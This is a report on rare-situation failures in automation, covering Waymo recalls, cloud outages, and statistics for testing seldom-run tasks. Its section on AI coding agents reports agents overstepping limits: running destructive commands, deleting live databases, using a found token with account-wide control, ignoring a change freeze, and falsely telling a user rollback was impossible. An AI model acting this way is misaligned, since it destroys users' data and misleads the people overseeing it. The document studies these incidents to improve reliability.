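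Rivers reports that the cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. According to the recall report, quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo issued an update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and on November 9 three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permit there, acted on two incidents. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the DMV, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5. This may be a separate event from the one on November 9, or the same event with a different date. In the other incident, described in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), a car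 tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

Starting November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

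Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events behind the November recall. The repeated incidents show that the June update didn't eliminate the weakness. Whether it lowered the failure rate is unknown, because the reports omit how many closures the cars drove past correctly and the fleet grew during the year. Several cars often made the same mistake on the same day. Seven cars running the same program are much more likely to all miss a badly marked closure than seven human drivers, who differ in eyesight, experience and attention.

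### Police hand signals

The second November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from its view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped.

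The car could evidently read the officer's signal but failed to keep obeying it once the officer was out of sight. A test using a clear picture of an officer with a raised hand would not have revealed this problem. Neither would counting how often police officers appear in the training data, because the failure required an officer and an obstruction at the same moment. Such combinations are much rarer than either part alone, and there are far too many for a developer to list.

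### Collecting and simulating rare scenes

Developers begin by searching their cars' recordings, which is how Xu and colleagues built their dataset of difficult scenes. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would record about 600 new miles of comparable scenes weekly if they made up 0.03% of its driving. Large fleets have an advantage in rare situations because they encounter more of them.

A model's driving in a rare scene is also hard to score. The simplest method compares the path the model plans with the path the recorded car took, but there may be several good ways around a fallen tree, and the recorded car may not have taken the best one. Xu and colleagues therefore asked people to rate different paths through each scene, and score a model by how closely its path matches the ones the raters preferred.

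Simulation can turn one recorded scene into many. A developer could take a recording of an officer stopping traffic, add a lorry that hides the officer for three seconds, and check that the car stays where it is. Varying the lorry's speed, size and arrival time would give hundreds of versions. However, a plain replay becomes unrealistic once the simulated car does something the recorded car did not, because the other drivers would have reacted. The simulator must then generate their reactions, and the less realistic these are, the less reliable the test is. Some simulators generate whole scenes, including the camera images, so that developers can test events that no car has yet met.

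Developers can also stage scenes with real vehicles. Paoletto reports that when Waymo expands, it uses closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. These methods suit the school-bus fault particularly well, because a developer could keep a collection of school-bus scenes and test every new release on them, including releases meant to change something else.

Simulating a single car would not have exposed the blackout problem, because it arose from the number of requests for help from cars. To find it, Waymo would have had to simulate the whole fleet and the people answering the requests, or hold a drill. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Axios that the company should stage mock disasters and invite city officials.

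### From robotaxis to office agents

The Waymo record doesn't show whether a system does worse in situations that were rare in its training data. None of the recall reports gives the frequency of school buses or closed lanes in that data, and two of them attribute the failures to the order in which the software ranked competing goals. Office agents can face similar conflicts. For example, an instruction to pay suppliers promptly may work well for most of the year but conflict with a freeze on payments during the year-end close, and an agent given both rules can still put the wrong one first.

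Failures that occur together are probably a greater danger for office agents than for robotaxis, because thousands of firms may use the same underlying model. If the model misreads a new tax rule, the same error could enter all their accounts within a few weeks. Requests for help may also come in bunches. A firm can plan for those at the year-end close, but an outage at a payment provider could leave every refund agent needing instructions at once.

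The failure rates themselves don't apply to office agents, because a robotaxi has to respond to an officer within seconds, whereas an agent preparing annual accounts can read a procedure, check its work and wait a day for an answer. Waiting is also usually safer in an office than on the road, although an agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave customers locked out, much as a car that stops in a junction blocks traffic.

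Office failures are also harder to notice. The school district in Austin learned of the violations from cameras on its buses, and a passing driver filmed the car on Highway 280. But if an agent posts an invoice to the wrong year, the firm may not discover the error until an audit.

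## Incidents in seldom-used operations

A yearly job can go wrong even if the person or agent doing it makes no mistake, because something it depends on may have broken since last year. A dormant fault is a defect in something seldom used that goes unnoticed until someone uses it. Such faults can build up while the procedure stays the same, as certificates expire, suppliers change their interfaces, tax rules change, instructions go out of date, and the one person who knew the workaround leaves. The same things happen to daily work, but somebody usually notices within a day.

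Suppose that in any month there is a 2% chance of a change that breaks a procedure. If the firm runs the procedure every week, the chance that a given run meets a new break is about 0.5%. If the firm runs it once a year, the chance is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

For a job done once in ten years, the chance that something has broken since the last run is about 91%. The weekly procedure breaks just as often, but the firm can fix and rerun it, and only the past week's changes could have caused the break. On the yearly run, the staff may face several breaks at once, close to a deadline.

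Even a system in constant use can fail when it depends on a task that people rarely do. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate* describes an outage in February 2013, when an expired certificate disrupted encrypted traffic to the company's cloud storage worldwide. Computers used the certificate all the time, but it needed renewing only occasionally.

The best-documented dormant faults are in conventional automation, because a regulator and the cloud companies involved have published detailed accounts of them. An agent that took over these operations would encounter the same faults.

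### Knight Capital's retired code

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2005.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled. The defect did no harm for seven years because nobody ran the function.

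In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, where the switch still started Power Peg. When 212 customer orders reached that server, it sent millions of orders into the market, which led to over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and losses averaging roughly $10 million a minute.

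The rare operations here were the installation of new code for a one-off launch and the accidental revival of the old code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Someone who checked one server at random would have had only a one-in-eight chance of picking the faulty one. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the regulator's charges, according to a database at NYU Law.

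### Azure's leap-day outage

Each time Microsoft's cloud service Azure started a new virtual machine, a program on the machine created a security certificate valid for one year. The program calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year. On February 29, 2012, this gave February 29, 2013, a date that doesn't exist, so the program stopped and the machine couldn't finish starting. Creating a certificate was routine and only the date was rare, so this was an unusual form of a common task, like a robotaxi crossing a junction with a police officer in it.

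According to Microsoft's account, automatic repairs then spread the damage. After three failed starts, the control software marked a server as broken and moved its virtual machines to healthy servers, where the same bug stopped them again. Once the number of faulty servers in a cluster of about 1,000 reached a preset limit, the automatic repairs stopped and engineers took over. They found the bug within three hours of the first failures. To keep customers from making things worse, they switched off the functions for managing applications in every cluster worldwide, which Microsoft had never done before.

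The emergency repair caused a second outage. Seven clusters had been partway through a software update when the leap-day bug occurred. Updates normally take many hours because they reach the servers in stages, but the engineers chose to update all the servers in these clusters at once. Their package combined an older component with networking software written for a newer one. They had tried it on one server, where the virtual machines started and seemed healthy, but they had not tested the network connection. The update disconnected every virtual machine in the seven clusters from the network, including those the bug had not affected.

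Microsoft reported all services healthy about 34 hours after the first failures. It credited customers of four services with 33% of their bill for the affected month, whether or not the outage had affected them. A test with the clock set to February 29 would have exposed the first fault. The second arose in an operation that the engineers improvised overnight, so nobody could have rehearsed that exact repair.

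### Recovery from two Amazon outages

In February 2017, Amazon's storage service S3 failed in its Northern Virginia region for more than four hours, disrupting companies such as Slack and Trello (King, 2017). It began when an employee doing a routine job from an established playbook mistyped part of a command and removed more servers than intended, according to the *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

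S3 can normally lose servers without customers noticing. In this outage, two of its subsystems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions "for many years". The restart procedure still worked, but S3 had grown enormously in the meantime, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than the engineers expected. For the first two hours, AWS also couldn't update the individual entries on its public status page, because the tool it used to update them depended on S3.

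Amazon's outage of October 2025 lasted much longer, mainly because of problems that arose after engineers had fixed the original fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the outage began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services rely. Several copies of one program keep DynamoDB's network addresses up to date. One copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as obsolete, which left DynamoDB with no address.

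| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB becomes unreachable |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring its addresses |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the server manager |
| 5:28 am | Customers can start some new virtual machines again |
| 10:36 am | Network settings reach new machines without delay |
| 2:20 pm | The outage ends |

The server manager keeps a lease, a regularly renewed record, for each physical server. A server without a lease can't take new virtual machines. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down, and when it came back, the manager tried to renew them across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and the manager queued them again. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. The engineers worked carefully to avoid causing new problems and needed nearly two hours to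 find a remedy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why smaller failures might never have revealed the problem. Suppose the manager can renew c = 1,000 leases a minute, works on all the waiting ones side by side, and abandons any attempt after T = 10 minutes. If n leases are waiting, each takes n / c minutes, so the manager recovers only if

n / c < T

With 8,000 leases waiting, every renewal finishes in 8 minutes. With 50,000, each would need 50 minutes, so they all time out and the manager starts over. A system like this recovers by itself from any failure that leaves fewer than 10,000 leases waiting, but not from larger ones. Limiting the incoming work helps because it reduces the number of leases waiting.

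AWS did not publish the cost of either outage. The October 2025 outage disrupted apps such as Duolingo and Snapchat, according to DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025).

### The DataTalks.Club migration

The fullest account of an agent failing during a rare operation is *How I Dropped Our Production Database* by Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering. He described how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the courses' database on February 26, 2026. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings.

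Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description and uses a state file to list what it has created. The agent advised him to set up the new site separately from the course platform. He declined because sharing some resources would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He was also working on a new computer and had forgotten that the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began to create them all again. He later told Rootly, in the interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he had expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so it was already carrying out the plan while he was still thinking about the number.

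Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from his old computer that contained the real state file. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, replacing the list of duplicates with one that included the live course platform. The agent then suggested that `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list, would be simpler than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let the agent run the command.

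At first he wasn't worried, because Amazon made a backup every night. But the backups had disappeared along with the database. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his Amazon bill, and Amazon's staff found a copy that customers can't see. They used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion.

Two dormant faults contributed to this. Grigorev believed that he kept the state file in online storage and had no sign otherwise until he changed computers. He also had evidence every night that the backups were running, but he had never fully tested a restore, an operation that can go unused all year even when backups run daily.

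He doesn't blame the agent. In the Rootly interview, he said he would not have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run the command by hand, but that he should have checked that the cleanup was finished before mentioning the archive. He thinks the real problem was that the agent could reach the live system at all.

This loss seems to have required both a rare task and broad permissions. On an ordinary day there would have been no duplicates to clean up and no second state file to confuse with the first. But if the agent had been unable to delete the live database, the same confusion would have taken up an evening of Grigorev's time at most. The permissions were also dangerous outside the few days of the migration. The advice he turned down would probably have prevented the loss, since a separate project would not have needed the course platform's state file.

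Grigorev's skill may have made things worse. He teaches Terraform and said that running its commands on this system felt natural to him. He worked as confidently as he would on a routine task, although the usual assumptions were false that evening.

### Rarity or broad permissions

In the other well-known cases, the evidence points more clearly to permissions as the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur testing the product, had declared a freeze on all changes. The freeze was temporary, but he was using the agent for its ordinary job of building software. Replit's chief executive said that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete live data, and the company began separating development and live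 databases automatically. That separation would have protected the records even if the agent had ignored the freeze.

Rarity is a better explanation for the agent's second mistake. It told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier version, but he tried and recovered the data. People restore databases much less often than they change them, so the agent may have learned less about restoring them, though nobody has tested this. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence about the cause because a language model can produce a plausible human explanation for an error whether or not that explanation is accurate.

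In April 2026, an AI coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data (AI Incident Database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database*, 2026). The deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026).

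An AI agent deleted a volume that PocketOS kept with the hosting company Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, explains how a single command could do this. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older route into the system that deleted the volume immediately. This gap resembles a dormant fault, since Railway had added the safeguard to the website but not to the older route. But the task was routine, and the agent could have done the same damage with that token on any day. Railway recovered the data.

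Amazon had a smaller incident in December 2025. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported a 13-hour interruption to a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, saying that a role had the wrong access rights and that the same could have happened with any tool. It then required a second person's review for access to live systems, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). Both explanations may be accurate, because the agent may have made a bad choice that it could carry out only with those access rights.

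Rebuilding a live system from scratch is rare, and the reports don't suggest that anyone had asked Kiro to do it. The PocketOS agent wasn't told to delete a volume either, and the agent at DataTalks.Club proposed the destructive command itself. An agent can turn a routine job into a rare operation by choosing a drastic method. A firm that lists only the tasks it assigns will therefore leave these operations out of its operational profile.

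In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test copy, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on a Russian security site. Backups saved only part of the data. The operation may have been routine, although the site files the story under "migration", which can suggest a rare job. The article also mentions Prisma, a programming tool whose "migrations" are routine changes to a database's structure. The agent's unlimited rights, which the article stresses, are a more convincing cause than rarity.

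Agents can destroy files even during routine tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the loss of a year of lecture notes during a simple clerical job. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a show's finished season, which could not be restored from the backup because that failed too. In several of these cases, rarity affected the recovery more clearly than the deletion.

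### Outdated instructions

Outdated instructions can cause a failure even when the agent takes no action itself. In March 2026, Amazon said one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems should have kept one person's error from spreading so far.

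The newsletter Last Week in AWS found this a weak defence, since the tool still gave the bad advice that led to the outage. An engineer who read the page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed an old date or the name of a discontinued system, which an agent's summary can leave out. Amazon hasn't disclosed what the engineer was trying to do or how often it comes up, so the case shows the danger of outdated instructions but may not involve a rare task.

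### Agents on call

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to handle outages at any hour. In August 2026, Tane argued in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should take over as first responders. They would investigate every alert, fix what they could, and call a person only for something "genuinely novel", after collecting the evidence. Because agents don't need sleep, a company could also have them check thousands of weak signals that it now ignores to spare its staff. Tane is building a company based on this idea.

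Agents can already do some of this work. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an engineer who received a message one evening that about 44 software tests had stopped running. He once would have spent an hour investigating, but Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a new feature that morning. This is good evidence that agents can handle common faults in building and testing software, where a wrong repair does limited harm.

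Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, agrees in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents will fix many outages, but worries about what will happen when an outage is too complex for them. Tane expects the agents to call a person at that point, while Hochstein expects them to try a repair that makes things worse, and then perhaps another. The people who step in would have to understand the original failure and everything the agents had done since, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

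The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent can recognize an outage it can't handle. If it mistakes a new kind of failure for a familiar one, it has no reason to call for help. The confidence scores in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability tests are relevant to this ability, but those tests covered web research and airline customer service, not outages.

Hochstein assumes that agents can change live systems without asking, but Tane wants most investigations to end in a proposed change that an engineer accepts or rejects, although he allows some automatic repairs. Hochstein's scenario is less likely where a person must approve each change.

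In Azure's leap-day outage, which didn't involve AI, automated software misdiagnosed the bug as broken hardware, and its repairs spread the failure until they reached a fixed limit. The limit worked because it was based on a count of faulty servers and didn't depend on the software detecting its own misdiagnosis. The engineers who took over then caused a second outage, so a fair comparison would measure agents against tired engineers working at night, who also make bad repairs.

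Tane suggests a trial in which an agent gets read-only access to one noisy alert for two weeks, while engineers compare its conclusions with their own. This is a sensible way to test the agent on common problems, but a company that has one severe, unfamiliar outage a year has only about a 4% chance of having it during the trial. A successful trial might persuade the company to give the agent more power, even though nobody has seen how it behaves in the kind of outage that worries Hochstein.

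### The missing successes

Like the reports on robotaxis, these accounts show how a failure happened but not how often such failures occur. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an outage has broad and significant effects on customers, which excludes small failures in recovery procedures and recoveries that went to plan. The public learns of agents' failures mostly when the owner writes about them or a journalist hears of them, and a deleted company database is more likely to be reported than a wrong date in an invoice.

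Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits from publicizing such cases, but the larger problem is that the list doesn't show how many similar jobs agents completed safely. The failure rate would be very low if they had completed a million, but alarming if they had completed only a thousand.

The reports can also contain errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. Software generated at least part of the entry. A researcher using such entries to compare the damage from incidents would greatly overstate the damage from this one.

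Companies may also disagree with reporters about whether AI was involved. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal Amazon document about the shopping site's outages. The first named changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says only one incident involved AI tools, so a researcher's count of AI incidents there depends on which account they accept.

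In hindsight, rarity can look more important than it may be. After a failure, investigators look for whatever was unusual that day, and they nearly always find something. Grigorev had just changed computers, but many developers change computers without losing anything, and nobody investigates those cases.

A short calculation shows how much the missing numbers matter. Let Fᵣ and F꜀ be the numbers of published failures in rare and common jobs, Nᵣ and N꜀ the numbers of such jobs that agents did, and wᵣ and w꜀ the chances that somebody writes up a failure. Then:

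Failure rate on rare jobs / failure rate on common jobs = (Fᵣ / F꜀) × (N꜀ / Nᵣ) × (w꜀ / wᵣ)

Suppose 50 of the 200 reports in a collection are about rare jobs and the other 150 are about common ones, so Fᵣ / F꜀ is 1/3. The answer then depends on two numbers that nobody has measured.

| Rare jobs as a share of all jobs | Failures equally likely to be written up | Rare failures ten times as likely to be written up |
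|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 times the common rate | 3.3 times |
| 5% | 6.3 times | 0.6 times |

The same 200 reports could mean that agents fail 33 times as often on rare jobs as on common ones, or that they fail less often. A firm could avoid this ambiguity for its own work by recording every migration, restore and year-end close that an agent attempts, including the uneventful ones.

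## How much testing a rare task needs

A firm that uses an agent for its year-end close gets only one result a year. Even five successes in a row are weak evidence that the agent is reliable, because an agent that fails at one close in five would produce the same record about a third of the time.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails at a task with a fixed probability θ, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n attempts without a failure is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of θ that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound:

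θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is above 30, this is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. The shortcut is too rough for the short records of yearly tasks, which need the exact formula.

| Clean record | Attempts | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
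|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly task, five years | 5 | 45% | 60% |
| Monthly task, one year | 12 | 22% | 25% |
| Weekly task, one year | 52 | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Task done each workday, one year | 260 | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is at least 99% reliable takes 299 attempts without a failure. An agent that handles 300 refunds a day could complete that many in a day, but an agent that does a task once a year would need 299 years.

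The 45% figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent with five clean closes may well fail far less often, but five closes are too few to show that. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a guide for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) write that, under reasonable assumptions, a clean record supports only about an even chance that the next stretch of the same length will also be clean.

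If a program fails even once during testing, testers need many more runs. Strigini and Littlewood calculate that testers need 4,602 runs without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a thousand uses. If one run fails, they need 6,635 in total, and if two fail, 8,402.

A firm usually knows more than its five results show, for example because it has watched the agent do month-end closes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use such knowledge openly. One way is to count it as earlier attempts. Suppose the firm treats its experience of similar work as equivalent to 20 attempts with 2 failures, a rate of 10%. Adding five clean year-end closes makes 2 failures in 25, or 8%. The estimate changes little because it still rests mostly on the judgement that month-end closes are a fair guide to year-end ones.

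The same paper warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. If a failed close costs $200,000, a firm that treats 45% as the failure rate will expect to lose $90,000 a year. It might then replace the agent with a contractor who has 30 clean closes and an upper bound of about 10%, although the contractor's bound may be lower only because the record is longer.

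These figures also depend on someone noticing the failures. If the firm's checks catch a share O of them, the formula gives a bound on O × θ, and the firm has to divide that bound by O to get one on θ. If the checks catch 80% of failures, five years with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 56%.

A firm can run the agent on copies of its books instead of waiting 299 years. But 299 runs on last year's books would all contain the same invoices and the same awkward exceptions. They would show that the agent can reliably close last year's books, but would be much weaker evidence that it can close next year's. The formula requires independent cases drawn from the closes the agent might face, and these are much harder to get than repeated runs.

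Updates also make it harder to build a track record. In some safety-critical fields, such as nuclear power, assessors treat any changed program as a new one with no record. The model behind a commercial agent may change several times between one year-end and the next, so under that rule its record on a yearly task would never cover more than one run. The rule is probably too strict for most office work, where an earlier version's results are still some evidence about the current one, though five year-end closes by five versions of an agent are weaker evidence than five by the same version.

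### Testing in proportion to use

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed dividing limited testing effort according to use. The developer draws up an operational profile, which gives each operation's share of total use, and tests each operation in proportion to that share. If the project runs out of time, the most used operations will have had the most testing.

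In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa describes a call-forwarding service where handling incoming faxes made up 17% of use, so that task received 85 of the 500 test cases. Developers often worry that they don't know such shares, but Musa found that the business side of a company usually has the data, since somebody had to estimate use to justify building the product.

The method has a good record on ordinary software. Customers of one AT&T telephone switch reported a tenth as many problems after the company adopted Musa's approach, although a comparison of two releases can't show how much of the drop came from the profile. According to Strigini and Littlewood, Musa reported that 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of use, so testing those operations first quickly made the system more reliable.

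For rare tasks, the same method provides almost no testing. If a task makes up 0.1% of an agent's jobs, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen tests all miss it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Random tests can also include the task without revealing the weakness. In the earlier example of a firm with 10,000 jobs a year, the agent fails at 40% of the rare ones. About two thirds of random sets of 1,000 tests would contain no failure on a rare job.

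A tester can make sure the rare task is tested by reserving a fixed number of tests for each kind of work, which statisticians call stratified sampling. If the tests were divided in proportion to use, the rare task would get exactly one, and the agent's measured success rate on it could only be 0% or 100%.

Even ten tests of a rare task can give a misleading failure rate. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a program that fails only on one kind of input, which makes up 1% of use, and fails on a tenth of those inputs. Out of 1,000 tests, ten use that kind of input. The tester has a 35% chance of seeing no failures and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which would make the program look at least twice as bad as it is. If 100 of the tests use that kind of input instead, the tester will see between 6 and 15 failures about 90% of the time, which is a reasonable guide to the true rate.

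Strigini and Littlewood note that code for recovering from hardware failures or corrupted data often gets little testing and may fail too often when a program needs it. But if the code runs very seldom, fixing it may hardly improve overall reliability, and the effort could be better spent elsewhere, so they don't recommend extra tests for every rare function. The argument for more testing is stronger when a failure would be severe. Musa made the same exception, adjusting test frequencies for critical operations.

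An operational profile is also specific to its user. A vendor may test its agent on an average customer's work, but perhaps no actual customer has that mix. Suppose the rare job in the example is a year-end close, with a 60% success rate, and an accountancy practice does 300 closes among its 10,000 jobs. The agent would succeed on 98.3% of the practice's jobs, compared with 99.46% at the first firm. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, showed how to adjust a reliability bound when a program's use changes, based on how often each segment of its code runs. An agent's language model has no separate segment for closes, so a customer would instead need the vendor's success rate for each kind of task.

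Profiles also change over time. Strigini and Littlewood point out that people use new software in ways its developers didn't foresee, and that adding a feature can change how often they use the old ones. A firm that first uses its agent to process refunds may be using it for database migrations a year later, which the original tests would not cover.

### Testing where failures cost most

A firm can account for the cost of failures when it plans its tests. In *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, Gutjahr (1995) proposed measuring unreliability by the expected cost of failures in actual use, and worked out how to choose tests to estimate that cost most precisely.

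For an agent with a few kinds of task, the calculation is short. As before, pᵢ is a task's share of the N jobs in a year, sᵢ the agent's success rate and cᵢ the cost of a failure. If the firm runs nᵢ tests of task i, the standard error of its estimated yearly loss, a measure of how far the estimate typically lies from the truth, is

N × √[ Σ (pᵢ cᵢ)² sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) / nᵢ ]

For a fixed total number of tests, this is smallest when

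nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ cᵢ √[sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)]

The square root measures how unpredictable a single result is. It is largest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, because one test would then be enough to predict the rest.

In the 10,000-job example, a routine failure costs $50 and a rare one $200,000:

Routine: 0.999 × 50 × √(0.995 × 0.005) ≈ 3.5

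Rare: 0.001 × 200,000 × √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 98.0

The rare task gets 98.0 / 101.5 of the tests, or about 965 of 1,000. The true expected loss is about $802,500 a year. The next table shows how precisely different plans would estimate it.

| Plan for 1,000 tests | Routine | Rare | Standard error of yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 999 | 1 | $980,000 |
| A tenth for the rare task | 900 | 100 | $98,000 |
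| Half each | 500 | 500 | $44,000 |
| By the formula | 35 | 965 | $32,000 |

The plan based on use is useless for this purpose because its error is larger than the loss. An even split requires no calculation and achieves most of the possible improvement. It also leaves 500 tests for the routine work. With only 35, the firm would probably see no routine failures and learn little about a task its agent does nearly 10,000 times a year.

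Under such a plan, with 965 rare tests and 35 routine ones, the agent's raw score would be only about 61%. The firm can recover the overall 99.46% by weighting each task's measured pass rate by its share of real use, as in the earlier formula.

The extra tests of the rare task therefore don't bias the average, as long as the firm knows the shares. But Strigini and Littlewood advise excluding tests from the statistics if someone picked them because they looked likely to fail, since those tests don't represent the task as it normally occurs.

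To use the formula, the firm needs the success rates that the tests are meant to measure, so it has to start with a guess. In this example a bad guess does little harm unless it is 100%, which would give the task no tests. If the firm assumed 99.5% success on both the rare task and the routine one, the rare task would still get 800 tests because its failures are so expensive. A firm can protect itself by first running perhaps 50 tests of each task, using those results to plan the rest, and setting a minimum number of tests for any task whose failures are expensive.

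Strigini and Littlewood warn that concentrating tests where failures seem likely can be worse than an unbiased test plan if the guess is wrong. They make an exception for concentrating on tasks whose failures are more critical, because that choice is based on harm rather than a guess about the failure rate. They suggest setting a stricter target for such tasks and basing the number of tests on it. Suppose the firm will accept an expected loss of $20,000 a year from each kind of work. The routine failure rate then has to be below 4%, which takes 74 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence. The rare failure rate has to be below 1%, which takes 299.

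Tests may also differ greatly in price. A refund test might cost $1 in computing, while a realistic rehearsal of a close might cost $400, mostly to pay an accountant to check the result. The standard adjustment divides each task's weight by the square root of the cost of one test. With a budget of $100,000, the firm would run about 250 tests of the rare task and 180 of the routine one.

### Faults that appear between tests

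A procedure that passed 299 tests in January may have developed a dormant fault by December. Engineers have long had this problem with safety equipment, such as a valve that should shut off a pipeline in an emergency but otherwise does nothing for years. The international safety standard IEC 61508 classes such equipment as "low demand" if it is needed no more than once a year, and offers a simple formula for it:

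Average probability of failure when needed ≈ λτ / 2

Here λ is the number of dormant faults that arise per year, and τ is the time between full tests, in years. Just after a successful test, the chance of a dormant fault is near zero. It then rises to about λτ just before the next test, so the average is about λτ/2.

Suppose a procedure for restoring a firm's systems develops a dormant fault once every ten years on average. If the firm tests it yearly, the procedure will be broken in about 5% of emergencies. Monthly testing lowers that to about 0.4%. These figures are approximations, calculated as half the fault rate times the interval between tests, and this method overestimates the risk when intervals are long. For a test every ten years, it gives 50%, whereas the exact average is about 37%.

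The average applies to emergencies because they can come at any moment. A firm knows the date of its year-end close, so it can test the procedure shortly beforehand. With the same fault rate, a test one week before the close leaves only about a 0.2% chance that a new fault will appear in between. That one test is better than twelve monthly ones, because the last monthly test might be four weeks old by the time of the close. The firm needs to leave enough time to repair whatever the test finds.

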